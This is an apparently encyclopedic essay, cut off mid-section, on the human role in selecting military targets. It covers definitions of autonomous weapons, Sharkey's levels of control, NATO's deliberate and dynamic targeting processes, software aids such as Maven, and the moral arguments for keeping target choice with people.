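# Who chooses the target: the human role in targeting decisions in war

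## The claim that people should choose the targets

Target selection in war is how armed forces narrow the many things they could attack to the person or object they will attack. Some weapons do the last part of this themselves. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors and software determine which missile, radar or vehicle it hits. In *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026) traces this practice to radar-guided guns such as the US Navy's Phalanx, which entered service in 1980 and shoots at incoming threats. As sensors and software improve, such weapons can attack more kinds of target in more kinds of place. Many lawyers, campaigners and officials have responded that choosing what to attack is the most basic human function in war and should stay with people. What this would require depends on what a person must do to have chosen a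 target.

The same officer could destroy the same truck, which carries a rocket launcher, in any of three ways. The officer could watch the truck on drone video, decide that it is a launcher and fire a missile at it. The officer could instead send a weapon into a valley for forty minutes with the order "find launchers in this valley", without having seen any truck, and the weapon would detect a vehicle of the right shape and heat and dive on it. Or software could sift the drone video and flag the truck as a probable launcher, and the officer would look at the picture and accept the identification before a missile is fired.

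These descriptions match three versions of the principle that people should choose targets. Under *choice of a specific target*, a person picks the individual object, person or known group that the weapon will strike. Under *choice of a target class*, a person sets the kind of target, the area and the time, and the weapon finds the individual targets that fit. Under *approval of a proposed target*, software nominates a target and a person accepts or rejects it. If the truck turns out to belong to a farmer and carry irrigation pipe, the officer's part in the mistake differs in each version. The officer with the video misjudged that truck. The officer who sent a weapon into the valley made judgements about launchers and the valley, but not about that truck. The officer who accepted the flag agreed with the software's mistake, and how much that agreement meant depends on how long the officer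 looked and what other information was available.

In real strikes, it can be harder to tell whether a person or software chose the target. Outlook India (2026), drawing on a New York Times investigation, reported that Russian operators directed a drone towards a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, and that software on board then appeared to pick the exact object to hit, probably propane tanks. The strike killed three civilians. The account is based on recovered hardware and the assessments of Ukrainian officers and specialists, and Russia has not publicly confirmed it. Who chose the target depends on whether the target was the gas station, which people picked, or the tanks, which software appears to have picked. Neither answer settles whether the attack was lawful.

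### What counts as selecting

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage (use force against) targets without further human intervention. It selects a target by matching what its sensors detect against a target profile, a stored set of features such as the shape or radar signature of a type of vehicle. *Target profiles* (2020), from the British campaign group Article 36, describes the profile as the set of conditions under which a system will apply force. According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, the user therefore cannot choose, or even know, the specific target or the precise time and place of the strike. This point is central to the ICRC's case.

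An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence. The ICRC counts landmines as autonomous weapons, if unsophisticated ones. Sari disagrees, arguing that a mine merely reacts to whatever sets it off, whereas selecting a target means preferring it to other candidates by some criterion. The disagreement matters little for mines, which have their own treaty rules, but Sari's reading seems closer to what worries people about newer weapons, which is that they can pass over one vehicle and strike the next.

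The ICRC's definition excludes a missile that homes on a ship its crew has already picked, because even a missile with sophisticated guidance does not select the target in that case. It also excludes decision-support systems, which find, rank or recommend targets but do not apply force themselves. A person makes at least one decision between the software's output and an attack. Because the definition requires both selection and engagement, it does not cover a person's approval of a proposed target, even where software has done most of the narrowing and the person only confirms the result.

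### In, on or out of the loop

Military and policy writers often sort weapons by a person's role in the "loop" from detection to attack. With a human in the loop, the weapon engages only targets that a person has selected. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects and engages targets while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody intervenes after activation. Outlook India notes that these are not universally agreed legal classes. The categories are also too coarse to establish who chose a target.

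ICRC (2014), the summary of an expert meeting that the ICRC held in March 2014, gives examples of each. Its in-the-loop example is a homing munition that flies to a location and searches there for pre-programmed categories of target, such as tanks. Its out-of-the-loop example is a loitering munition, a weapon that stays in the air over an area until it finds something to attack, sent to look for radar installations. The labels put these two weapons at opposite ends of the scale, although they do much the same thing. In both cases a person set the kind of target and the area, and the weapon found the particular target.

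"In the loop" also doesn't specify what the person does. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, observes that the phrase could mean pressing a button to start an attack, or even programming a weapon for a mission. The officer who studied the truck and the officer who accepted a flag after a glance are both in the loop. A supervisor on the loop can prevent a strike but has not picked the target. According to ICRC (2019), this kind of supervision requires awareness of the situation, enough time to intervene and a working means of doing so.

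### How selection became the defining function

The US Department of Defense's first directive on autonomy in weapons, issued on 21 November 2012, defined an autonomous weapon as one that "can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The department's current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), keeps that definition but drops the word "human", as Human Rights Watch (2023) pointed out. The change matters little, since the directive defines an operator as a person.

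The ICRC arrived at a similar test by asking which kinds of automation cause concern. Modern weapons automate navigation, flight control, communications and self-diagnosis, and few people object to functions such as autopilot. At the March 2014 meeting, attended by 21 states and 13 independent experts, the ICRC used the term "critical functions" for those that raise legal and ethical concerns: acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets. In May it took the term to a meeting of experts under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), where its statement, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), identified the central issue as the potential absence of human control over these functions. A year later the ICRC grouped searching, detecting, identifying and tracking under the word "select", so the usual list now has two items, selecting and attacking.

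Britain used a different test for some time. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, cite a 2017 Ministry of Defence definition, which required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose its own course of action. Under that definition, a weapon that hunts launchers in a valley would probably not be autonomous, because it does not understand why anyone wants the launchers destroyed. A House of Lords committee called the definition "out of step" with the one generally agreed internationally.

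Target selection is still part of the CCW talks, which states extended in November 2026 for two years without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). Sari quotes the draft text of June 2026, which covers systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target". It excludes a system if the people who plan, order or carry out an attack themselves decide which particular target or group it will strike. The draft therefore distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons by whether people choose the specific target or only a class of targets.

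International humanitarian law, the body of rules for conduct in war, does not mention autonomous weapons, but it applies to them. The rule of distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at military targets, never at civilians or civilian objects. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. The rule of precautions requires attackers to take feasible steps to spare civilians, including checking what they are about to hit. In the ICRC's view, these rules presuppose human judgement about the particular situation, and people cannot delegate that judgement to a machine.

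### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), offered a finer scale than the loop. He adapted it from research on how people supervise machines and presented it first at length in *Staying in the loop* (Sharkey 2016), then in a short guide for the CCW experts, *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey 2018). The last column below, which is not part of Sharkey's work, matches his levels to the three versions of the principle.

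| Level | Division of work | Sharkey's verdict | Version of the principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal | Choice of a specific target |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates | Choice of a specific target, from candidates that software supplies |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack | Unacceptable | Approval of a proposed target |
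| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto | Unacceptable | No exact match; nearest to choice of a target class, with a supervisor |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable | Choice of a target class, if a person has set the kind, area and time |

Level 1 requires a person to choose the target and sets conditions on how they choose it. Sharkey wants the commander to be fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, to be able to notice what has changed since the planning, to have time to think about the target's significance and the likely harm to others, and to have a quick way to call the attack off. A commander who orders a cruise missile strike on a building based on last week's photographs has chosen a specific target but does not meet level 1.

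Sharkey's verdict changes between levels 2 and 3 because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. He holds that experiments have shown this bias in operators who approve a single machine-generated solution. But he also warns that a ranked list at level 2 could lead people to take the top option unless they have the time and attention to deliberate. If so, the number of candidates on the screen doesn't really separate the two levels. How well operators check the machine's output depends largely on their time and attention, and a level 3 operator might have plenty of both or almost none.

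Sharkey's scale does not fit the choice of a target class well. Its levels describe what happens once there is a target to consider, but people who choose a target class do most of their work before then. Amoroso and Tamburrini, who borrow the scale, reword level 5 so that the program acts on mission goals that people defined at the planning or activation stage. This includes the earlier human role but does not grade it. A weapon that hunts launchers in an empty valley for forty minutes and a weapon that hunts any military vehicle across a province for a week would both be at level 5.

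### Who holds the claim and who doubts it

The strong form of the claim is that a person must pick each specific target. Sharkey holds something close to this and adds his conditions on deliberation. Article 36 has called for "meaningful human control" and wants it "over individual attacks". The term refers to a disputed standard for how much say people must keep over a weapon's use of force. Roff and Moyes (2021), who record Article 36's wording, add that others have used the term differently. Some participants in the ICRC's 2014 meeting went further on moral grounds, holding that human dignity requires the decision to take a life to remain with people, even when the person killed is a lawful target.

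The ICRC holds the strong form of the claim for attacks on people and a weaker form for attacks on objects. It wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target humans directly, along with any whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For other autonomous weapons, it asks for human supervision and for limits on the type of target, the area, the duration and the situations of use. In effect, people would choose a class of targets under tight conditions.

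Amoroso and Tamburrini also reject a single rule for all weapons, although they belong to ICRAC, the group that Sharkey chaired. They would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions, such as level 4 for defences against incoming rockets and missiles, but they would not allow level 5. They object to a Dutch approach, the "wider loop", in which commanders exercise control when they plan the attack. They argue that this helps little with targets of opportunity, which armed forces identify or select too late for deliberate planning. It also leaves the weapon unrestrained once deployed, which troubles them most where civilians are present. US policy is looser than any of these. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and does not require a person to pick each target.

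Sari questions the idea of selection itself. He argues that in military practice it is "not a single act of choice" but a long process in which staffs apply political, operational and legal criteria to a pool of candidates until a few remain. On this account, people do some of the selecting even for the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition that attacks radars without further confirmation, because somebody decided which radar signatures it would look for and where. Software also already does some of the selecting in strikes that a human officer orders. If Sari is right, asking whether a person or a machine chose the target is too simple, and anyone who wants to reserve the choice for people has to say which of the many choices they mean.

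## How armed forces select targets

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides the choice of a target among governments, intelligence analysts, a force commander and the crew who release the weapon, with lawyers advising throughout. Sari bases his account of selection largely on this doctrine. The doctrine is guidance for commanders, so it describes how staffs should work, which may differ from what they do in a particular war. It doesn't cover close combat or self-defence, in which soldiers fire without sending a target to a headquarters for approval.

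Armed forces select targets in two ways. *Deliberate targeting* is for targets that staffs know about early enough to plan for, and *dynamic targeting* is for those that appear, or that somebody finds, too late for that. Deliberate targeting is a cycle of six phases: the commander's guidance, target development, analysis of the available weapons, the commander's decision, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the results. In practice, staffs run some phases at the same time and revisit others, according to Roorda's *NATO's Targeting Process* (2015), which is based on the 2008 edition of NATO's targeting doctrine.

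### From everything in the area to a list of valid targets

Governments first decide which kinds of target the military may consider. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's main political body, approves *target sets*, which are broad groupings such as missiles, air defence forces or electric power. Nobody at this level considers individual targets, such as a particular truck. NATO's supreme commander proposes the sets together with the commander of the force that will fight. A force commander who later wants to attack something outside the approved sets has to go back to the Council.

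NATO gives 24 illustrative target sets. They include the general public and friendly or neutral media, because the alliance also uses the word "target" for people whose attitudes it wants to influence. Inclusion in a set therefore does not by itself permit an attack, and a legal assessment has to come before any engagement, whatever set the target belongs to.

Analysts then look for individual candidates, a step NATO calls target discovery. They start from a database of everything the alliance and its members have identified in the area, including places they must not hit. They study how the enemy's systems work, for instance how radars, launchers and command posts depend on one another, and prioritize the parts that contribute most to the enemy's ability to fight.

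During target development, analysts compile a file on each candidate target. In the basic stage, they record what the target is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like. In the intermediate stage, they work out how its loss would affect the enemy and how the enemy might compensate. This work takes analysts a lot of time, and Roorda notes that staffs fully develop only the highest-priority targets. Some candidates therefore drop out because no analyst is free to study them.

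Intelligence staff also check the accuracy of the evidence and seek agreement among specialists about what the target does. They coordinate these checks at least one level of command above the force that wants to strike. A candidate target that meets the standard goes forward for validation.

Validation is the first formal decision by someone in command about a particular target. The force commander, or a staff branch acting for the commander, chairs a board with operations, intelligence and legal staff. The board asks whether attacking the target would serve the commander's objectives, whether it would comply with international law and the rules of engagement, and whether the sources are credible. The lawyers advise, but the commander is responsible for the decision.

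Targets that pass go on the *joint target list*. Some also go on the *restricted target list*, which means they are valid but the force may attack them only at certain times or in certain ways, or may not attack them for now. Only the authority that imposed a restriction can lift it. The *no-strike list* holds things that law or policy protects, such as hospitals and schools.

NATO's members do not fully agree on the criteria for validating targets. Under NATO doctrine, a hospital that the enemy uses as a command post keeps its protected status as long as it also treats patients. The United States entered a reservation against this passage. It argued that an enemy could then protect a command post by placing it in a working hospital, and that military use removes a building's protected status. Such a hospital could therefore be validated as a target under American doctrine but not under NATO's.

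### From a valid target to a strike

Validating a target means only that the force may attack it. Staff then work out which weapons could produce the effect the commander wants and estimate the likely harm to civilians. NATO describes these estimates as an aid to the commander's judgement, not a replacement for it. If the expected harm exceeds the level the Council has delegated to the commander, a higher authority makes the decision.

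The commander then ranks the targets and approves the *joint prioritised target list*. This list is an order to subordinate commands to engage those targets, usually within a set period. Individual governments can still refuse to let their own forces take part. Roorda observes that commanders sometimes pick targets to suit the weapons they have, because weapons are scarce, although the formal process is to pick a target first and then a weapon to suit it.

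The last check is *positive identification*, which NATO defines as recognition of a target from its observed characteristics. It has two parts, function and location, and should give reasonable certainty that the target is a valid military objective. Sari writes that, at this point, the people about to attack must determine that they are attacking the target the board validated. They should cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the harm to civilians would be excessive.

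NATO's definition does not specify who or what must recognise the target. It covers both a person's view of the target and electronic systems that recognise a radar's emissions or an aircraft's identification signal. A requirement for positive identification therefore does not, by itself, require a person to look at the target.

After the strike, staff assess the result. They may recommend striking the target again or taking it off the list, and their findings feed into the next round of guidance.

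### When there is no time for a board

NATO uses a shorter sequence for targets that will be gone before a validation board can meet, such as a rocket launcher that stops in the open for twenty minutes. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit and assess.

In the *find* step, staff detect something and decide whether it deserves attention or a change of plan. To *fix* it, they identify it, establish its exact position, make a first assessment of the risks and work out how long they have. They *track* it with drones or other sensors to maintain the identification, and they watch how civilians nearby behave. In the *target* step, they check the estimate of civilian harm and the rules of engagement, choose a weapon and obtain final approval. They then *engage*, *exploit* any opportunity the strike creates, and *assess* whether they need to strike again.

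Staff apply much the same criteria as in the deliberate cycle, but less formally and with less information. Sari cites American doctrine that accepts that such targets may not have been characterised in as much detail before the attack.

NATO makes up for some of the lost time by taking some decisions in advance. The force commander approves a table of *time-sensitive targets*, ranked by priority. For each type, it lists the effect the commander wants, how much collateral damage is allowed and who may approve a strike. One entry in NATO's sample table is a loaded Scud launcher, a vehicle that carries a ballistic missile. If the launcher is within range of NATO forces or key infrastructure, the instruction is to engage it immediately with any available weapon, but the force commander must still approve the strike. A subordinate commander can approve a strike on a dangerous air defence missile,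 while the supreme commander must approve one on a member of the enemy's political leadership. Approval can also come from a much lower level when aircraft support troops on the ground, because the commander of those troops can let a controller in the field clear the release of weapons.

Roorda explains the difference between the two routes by noting that, at any moment, a force has some specific targets, such as a known vehicle at a known location, and others it has approved only as members of a set, such as enemy vehicles of a certain type. This is close to the difference between choosing a specific target and choosing a target class. But ordinary dynamic targeting starts with a class and ends with a specific target, because people find, fix and approve the individual vehicle before anyone fires at it. A weapon sent into a valley to look for launchers does those steps itself.

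### A worked example

Suppose a NATO force wants to stop rocket attacks from a border region. The numbers in this example are invented, only to show how the stages fit together, and the proportions could be very different in a real war.

| Stage | Left in the pool | What dropped out | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database of the region | 6,000 | | Analysts decide what to record |
| Political guidance | 1,800 | 4,200 outside the approved target sets | Governments approve rocket forces, air defences and military supplies as target sets |
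| Discovery | 400 | 1,400 that matter little or that nobody has time to study | Intelligence staff decide which candidates to develop |
| Development and quality control | 250 | 150 whose function or location the evidence does not establish | Analysts judge the evidence and its sources |
| Validation | 210 | 25 that would not serve the objectives and 15 that the law protects | The board accepts or rejects each target, and restricts 30 of those it accepts |
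| Prioritisation | 12 | 198 that can wait, or that would cost too many civilian lives | The commander approves the list for the next day |
| Final checks, including positive identification | 7 | 3 launchers that have moved and 2 depots where civilians have since arrived | Crews and their controllers decide whether to go ahead |

On the same day, a drone crew sees a truck that is not in the database. An intelligence officer judges that it carries a rocket launcher, which is listed in the table of time-sensitive targets. The crew tracks the truck for 15 minutes while staff check for civilians, and the commander approves an eighth strike. The truck went through most of the same tests as the other seven targets, but two or three people applied them in minutes.

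The number of candidates that a stage removes is a poor guide to its importance. In this example, governments excluded 4,200 candidates, far more than any other stage, without considering any of them. The crews and their controllers removed only five targets, but strikes on three of them would have hit empty ground or whatever had replaced the launchers, and strikes on the other two could have killed the civilians at the depots.

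### Where software already helps

Software could in principle do any of this, and it already does a good deal. Sari considers it best suited to discovery, because finding targets requires comparing more video, imagery and intercepted signals than analysts can get through. The American programme Project Maven detects and tracks objects in such material. Other tools compare a possible target's physical or electronic signature with those of known target types, and some reportedly help to rank targets. Software also supports validation by checking a nomination against several sources of data, as Israel's Habsora system reportedly does.

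Some of this work happens before a war begins. Israeli systems "bank" targets in databases that use AI to track and update thousands of them, according to *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI. The United States uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to host, manage and automate its targeting workflows. When NATO issued its doctrine, the alliance itself lacked some of the automated tools for late-stage technical work and relied on its members to provide precise coordinates, match weapons to targets and estimate civilian harm.

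Quality control is harder to automate because, Sari argues, judging whether intelligence is credible usually takes qualitative judgement that people cannot easily turn into rules. Suppose an informant reports that rockets are stored in a barn. Software can establish that trucks have visited the barn and that a suspect's phone was nearby. Detecting that the informant has a grudge against the farmer, or that three seemingly corroborating reports all started with the same rumour, is much harder. This argument is based on the nature of the task, not on measurements of what software can do, and it may weaken as software gets better at reading and comparing reports. Sari finds no system that yet automates the whole chain.

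The consequences of a software error depend on where in the chain it occurs. If software chooses which 400 candidates the analysts develop, people still decide on every strike, but they never see the other 1,400. If the software leaves out a real launcher, the force misses an opportunity. Wrongly including a farmer's truck is more dangerous, although the analysts, the board or the crew may catch the mistake if they have evidence other than the data that caused the error. For the no-strike list, omission is the more dangerous error. If software fails to identify a clinic and nobody adds it to the list, people further down the chain lose a warning they may be relying on.

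### Which choice the principle protects

NATO's process supports Sari's view that target selection involves many choices, so the sentence "a human selects the target" is ambiguous unless the speaker names the stage. In the example, the governments, analysts, board, commander and crews could each truthfully say that they selected the seven targets. A defence ministry could also say that people select its targets if software had chosen the 400 candidates, or even if a weapon had made the final identification. A critic could say that a machine selects them and agree with the ministry on every fact, because the two would be describing different stages.

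Some stages of targeting matter more than others, and human involvement in any one of them is not necessarily enough. There is a strong case for giving validation special weight, because it is the stage at which a commander, with legal advice, first judges a particular target, and later stages tend to build on that judgement. NATO wants formal records of decisions and advice "especially during Phases 2 and 4", the phases that contain validation and the commander's approval of the final list.

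Final identification matters because it is the only stage at which a person or system checks what is actually there. Everyone before that point has judged a file, which may be days old. Sari argues that the legal duty to verify a target also applies to the actual person or object attacked, which would make this stage hard to treat as a formality.

Roorda focuses instead on what he calls the central decision, the last moment at which people can still influence the violent effects. For a sniper, it is the pull of the trigger. For a cruise missile that operators can redirect in flight, it comes when redirection stops being feasible. For a platform that searches an area for tanks, it comes at launch, before anyone or anything has identified a tank. The person who launches the platform has to consider the situation, how the weapon is likely to behave, what might change before it strikes, how accurate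 the intelligence is, and what the law and orders require. If they are not convinced that the effects will stay within those requirements, Roorda says they should postpone or cancel the attack, or tighten its limits, for instance by reducing the area or shortening the time.

A sniper makes the central decision and the final identification almost at the same time, so it makes little difference which of the two is left to a person. With a searching weapon, a person makes Roorda's central decision, and the weapon makes the final identification later. His account shows that a person has made a serious and accountable choice, but that choice is about tanks in an area, and nobody has judged the vehicle that the weapon hits.

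A rule that people must both validate the target and make the final identification would be much clearer than a rule that people must select it. It would also apply to weapons that are not autonomous. The cruise missile strike based on last week's photographs, which falls short of Sharkey's level 1, would break the rule unless somebody checked the building again before the missile hit it. Anyone who considers final identification the essential human task must either restrict such strikes too or explain why an old judgement about one building is better than a fresh judgement about a class of vehicles.

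## Moral arguments for leaving the choice to people

NATO's doctrine leaves most targeting choices to people, but it doesn't explain why a machine should not make them. Philosophers and lawyers have offered at least five moral reasons. The main opposing argument, based only on results, is that a machine should choose if it would attack fewer civilians than a frightened or tired soldier.

The five reasons support different kinds of human involvement. Some justify requiring a person to pick the individual target, while others justify requiring only that a person had a say at an earlier stage or could still stop the attack. Most of the reasons concern killing people, so they may be weak arguments against a weapon that attacks unmanned radars.

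### Dignity and respect

Many people feel that being killed by a machine is degrading. Heyns (2017), a lawyer who had been the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called it "death by algorithm" and thought it challenged basic assumptions in ethics, law and religion. *Crimes of Dispassion*, by Renic and Schwarz, quotes his complaint that the victim cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, because there is a machine on the other side. The philosopher Peter Asaro was more concerned with judgement, and wrote that "justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky, 2025, *Programmed to Obey*).

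In 2016 the philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *Robots and Respect*, set out a fuller version of the argument:

1. Even in war, an attacker must treat the people under attack as persons, which takes a relationship between one human being and another.
2. When an autonomous weapon picks a target, no human being has decided that this person should die, so the relationship is missing.
3. The attack is therefore disrespectful, even if the weapon hits a lawful target and nobody else.

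The first premise comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that whatever we intentionally do to another person, we must treat him "as a subject". On Nagel's account, the rules of war already include this requirement, even for a soldier who is trying to kill him. A soldier who checks whether a man is a civilian accepts that the man might have a right not to be attacked, and to that extent treats him as a person.

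Sparrow himself gives the strongest reply to the second premise. He argues that the killer is the officer who sends out the weapon, not the weapon. She is trying to kill people with it, even though she doesn't know which people. An officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates usually doesn't know whom she will kill either, and a soldier who lays a mine leaves the victim's identity to chance. If they can have the right kind of relationship with their enemies, it is hard to see why the officer with the autonomous weapon could not.

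Sparrow therefore falls back on convention. Soldiers may kill an enemy in horrible ways but may not mutilate his corpse, because people generally understand mutilation as an insult to his humanity. Sparrow thinks most people already see sending a robot to kill in much the same way, and he cites a survey that found high levels of hostility to the idea. On this view, the officer does have a relationship with the people her weapon kills, but a disrespectful one. He admits that relying on convention makes the case "much weaker than critics might prefer", but thinks it is still strong enough to justify a treaty. This version of the argument would lose most of its force if people got used to autonomous weapons, as many have got used to cruise missiles.

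Neither version clearly requires a person to choose the specific target. If the cruise missile officer shows enough respect, the officer who sends a weapon into a valley to find launchers might too. If the second officer doesn't, it is doubtful that the first does. Sparrow accepts that the comparison could make people more uncomfortable about long-range weapons and mines, rather than less uncomfortable about autonomous ones. Anyone who uses the dignity argument to show that a person must choose the specific target probably has to object to much of existing warfare.

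The dignity argument doesn't apply to an empty radar station, but launchers, tanks and ships usually have crews. This means the argument doesn't fit very well with the ICRC's position, which is stricter about weapons that target people than about those that target objects. If a weapon strikes a launcher because it matched a target profile, the three soldiers inside die without anyone having considered them. A defender of the ICRC's position could say that the weapon was aimed at the launcher and not at the soldiers. That is true, but it does little to answer the objection, because the rules of war treat the crew as lawful targets and not as bystanders.

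### Acting for the right reasons

Suppose a soldier joins a just war because he hates an ethnic group and wants to kill its members. He obeys every rule and shoots only enemy combatants. Many people would still not want him in their army. The philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser use a case like this to argue that a killing is justified only if the killer chooses the right target and acts for the right reasons, for instance because the target is an enemy combatant whose death would help to win a just war. A machine does not act for reasons, so its attacks would lack something that justified killing needs, even if it identified targets better than any soldier.

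Schwarz and Renic (2025) argue in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* that killing has moral meaning only for human beings and that a machine cannot understand this meaning, so people must not hand it the decision to identify specific targets. Their claim is about understanding more than motive, but here too the machine lacks a capacity that the decision to kill requires, and greater accuracy would not supply it.

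The best reply is again that the weapon is a tool. Nobody expects a rifle to have reasons either. If launchers in the valley have been firing on a town, the officer who sends a weapon to destroy them has a good reason. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller presses this kind of point in an exchange that includes *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller 2025), his answer to several critics. His examples of older practices include "reconnaissance by fire", in which soldiers shoot at places where the enemy might be without having identified anyone there. Schwarz and Renic answer that those soldiers still understand what it means to kill somebody, even if they know nothing about the person they hit.

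This answer doesn't save the argument, because the officer who launches the autonomous weapon understands killing just as well as the soldiers do. To exclude her, the argument has to require a reason that concerns the particular person who dies, such as that *he* is a combatant. This version supports human choice of specific targets more directly than the dignity argument does. But many soldiers don't have such a reason, including a gunner who fires at a grid reference because an observer asked for it. An operator who accepts a target proposed by software may have one, but it may be no better than "the software flagged him".

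The requirement to act for the right reasons may not benefit the people under attack. If a weapon that cannot act for reasons would have spared a family that a well-meaning soldier killed, the family would surely have preferred the weapon. The requirement also has little force when the target is an object. A commander who destroys an empty bridge out of spite has a bad motive, but if the bridge was a proper target and nobody was hurt, it's hard to identify anyone he wronged.

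### Responsibility for wrongful deaths

Another argument, which Sparrow made in 2007, is that fighting a war justly requires that somebody can answer for wrongful deaths. If a weapon is autonomous enough, its programmers and commander cannot predict or control its choices, so it would be unfair to blame them. Blaming the weapon makes no sense, since nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that an army should not use such a weapon, because no one could answer for the wrongful deaths it caused. Philosophers now call this problem a *responsibility gap*.

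The argument depends on how much the weapon's behaviour resembles a choice. Suppose the weapon in the valley hits a farmer's truck. If the officer knew that farmers used the road and launched anyway, she is to blame. If a sensor broke in a way no one could have foreseen, there may be nobody to blame, but the same is true when a missile fired by a person goes astray because a fin came loose. The gap in responsibility arises only when the weapon works as designed and selects the truck, and nobody could have known that it would. This creates a new moral problem only if it is more than an accident.

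In *Robots and Respect*, Sparrow concedes that the argument has been controversial and that it probably relies on a richer idea of autonomy than most of the debate needs. At least some of the weapons then in development seemed to him to have no agency, and so to simply carry out their users' intentions. The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta disagrees. According to Renic and Schwarz, he holds that designing a machine to make all the critical decisions without human control already delegates responsibility for legal and ethical judgement to it.

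Both sides could be right about part of this. A commander can take responsibility for deploying a somewhat unpredictable weapon, much as the owner of a dangerous dog does. But whether she deserves blame for a particular death may depend on how much she could have known about the weapon and the place. Lawyers have also proposed ways to hold states or commanders accountable for the harm without settling who was morally at fault.

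This argument requires somebody with enough knowledge and authority to answer for the attack, but that person need not select the specific target. Roorda's account of the last decision before a weapon's release identifies such a person even for a weapon that searches an area. The argument does cover objects better than the first two arguments do, because the farmer is owed an explanation for the attack on his truck, and a town for the attack on its power station, whether or not anybody died.

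### The freedom not to attack a lawful target

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had a clear view and was entitled to shoot him, but didn't, partly because of the trousers. He wrote that he had come to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was visibly a fellow creature. Shany and Shereshevsky take the story from the philosopher Michael Walzer and use it to introduce an argument meant to hold even if autonomous weapons follow the law better than soldiers do.

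The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but never require them, so a soldier can decline to fire for any reason or none. An autonomous weapon attacks whatever fits its target profile, so once it has replaced the soldier, neither the people who deployed it nor its targets can expect any other outcome. Shany and Shereshevsky hold that the possibility of a different outcome is part of human dignity. It matters to the soldier, who remains more than an instrument of the war, and to the target, who can still hope to be spared. They conclude that people should keep the ability to intervene in each attack. They also worry that a force relying on these weapons could end up attacking every lawful target it can find, whereas human forces have always used only some of the violence that the law permits.

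The two scholars concede that the argument could be overridden if autonomous weapons dramatically reduced the harm done in war, although they think the argument raises the standard of proof for showing this. They also concede that it would weaken if engineers could build a weapon that sometimes held back as people do. They see few signs that any state plans to build one, and note that a machine trained to copy soldiers might pick up their fear and hatred along with their restraint.

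Heller has a more basic objection to arguments from compassion, which Shany and Shereshevsky quote from his earlier article. Anyone who counts the lives that soldiers spare must also count the civilians whom soldiers kill on purpose. Shany and Shereshevsky answer that their argument is about choice, not compassion, so even a target spared on a whim would count. This avoids Heller's objection but makes the argument harder to believe. An engineer could build a weapon that spares one lawful target in ten at random. Its targets could hope to be spared, but few people would say that it treated them with more dignity. The important part of Orwell's case seems to be that he noticed something about the man and responded to it. That makes the argument depend on compassion again, so Heller's objection applies.

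Of the five arguments, this one gives the least support to human *selection*. Shany and Shereshevsky ask for a person who can intervene in the targeting decision at some point in the engagement, and a supervisor with a veto would meet that requirement. They also say their argument does not rule out decision-support systems, because an operator who tends to defer to the software can still formally refuse. Sharkey, by contrast, rejects both a time-limited veto and approval of a proposed target. The formal freedom to refuse may also make little difference in practice. Orwell could spare the man because he saw the trousers, whereas an operator who sees a coordinate and a probability has almost nothing that could move her to refuse.

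The argument applies only in part to objects, since a radar cannot hope for mercy. But the law permits attacks on radars without requiring them, just as it does with people. A commander might spare a bridge that she could lawfully destroy because the town will need it after the war. A weapon sent to destroy bridges would not spare it unless somebody had thought to exclude it beforehand.

### Systematic and dispassionate killing

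The arguments so far concern what a single attack lacks when no person chooses its target. Renic and Schwarz are more concerned with how systematic killing affects the organisation that does it. They object to "intensified systematization", in which classification, calculation and efficiency come to dominate the killing, but not to all system in war, since the rules of war are themselves a kind of system. They argue that intensified systematization weakens restraint in two ways. It turns the people under attack into members of a category, so that their individual differences no longer matter, and it erodes the moral agency of the people who carry out the attacks. Autonomous weapons would make both effects worse because they kill by classification and at speed.

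For the second effect, Renic and Schwarz draw on the psychologist Herbert Kelman, who identified three processes that lead ordinary people to take part in mass violence. *Authorization* lets people hand their moral judgement to a superior. *Routinization* breaks the work into repeated tasks, so people have fewer decisions to make and more reason to concentrate on details. *Dehumanization* removes the victims from the group that moral rules apply to. Renic and Schwarz think that computer systems can take the superior's place in the first process, because users often cannot follow the software's calculations and defer to it.

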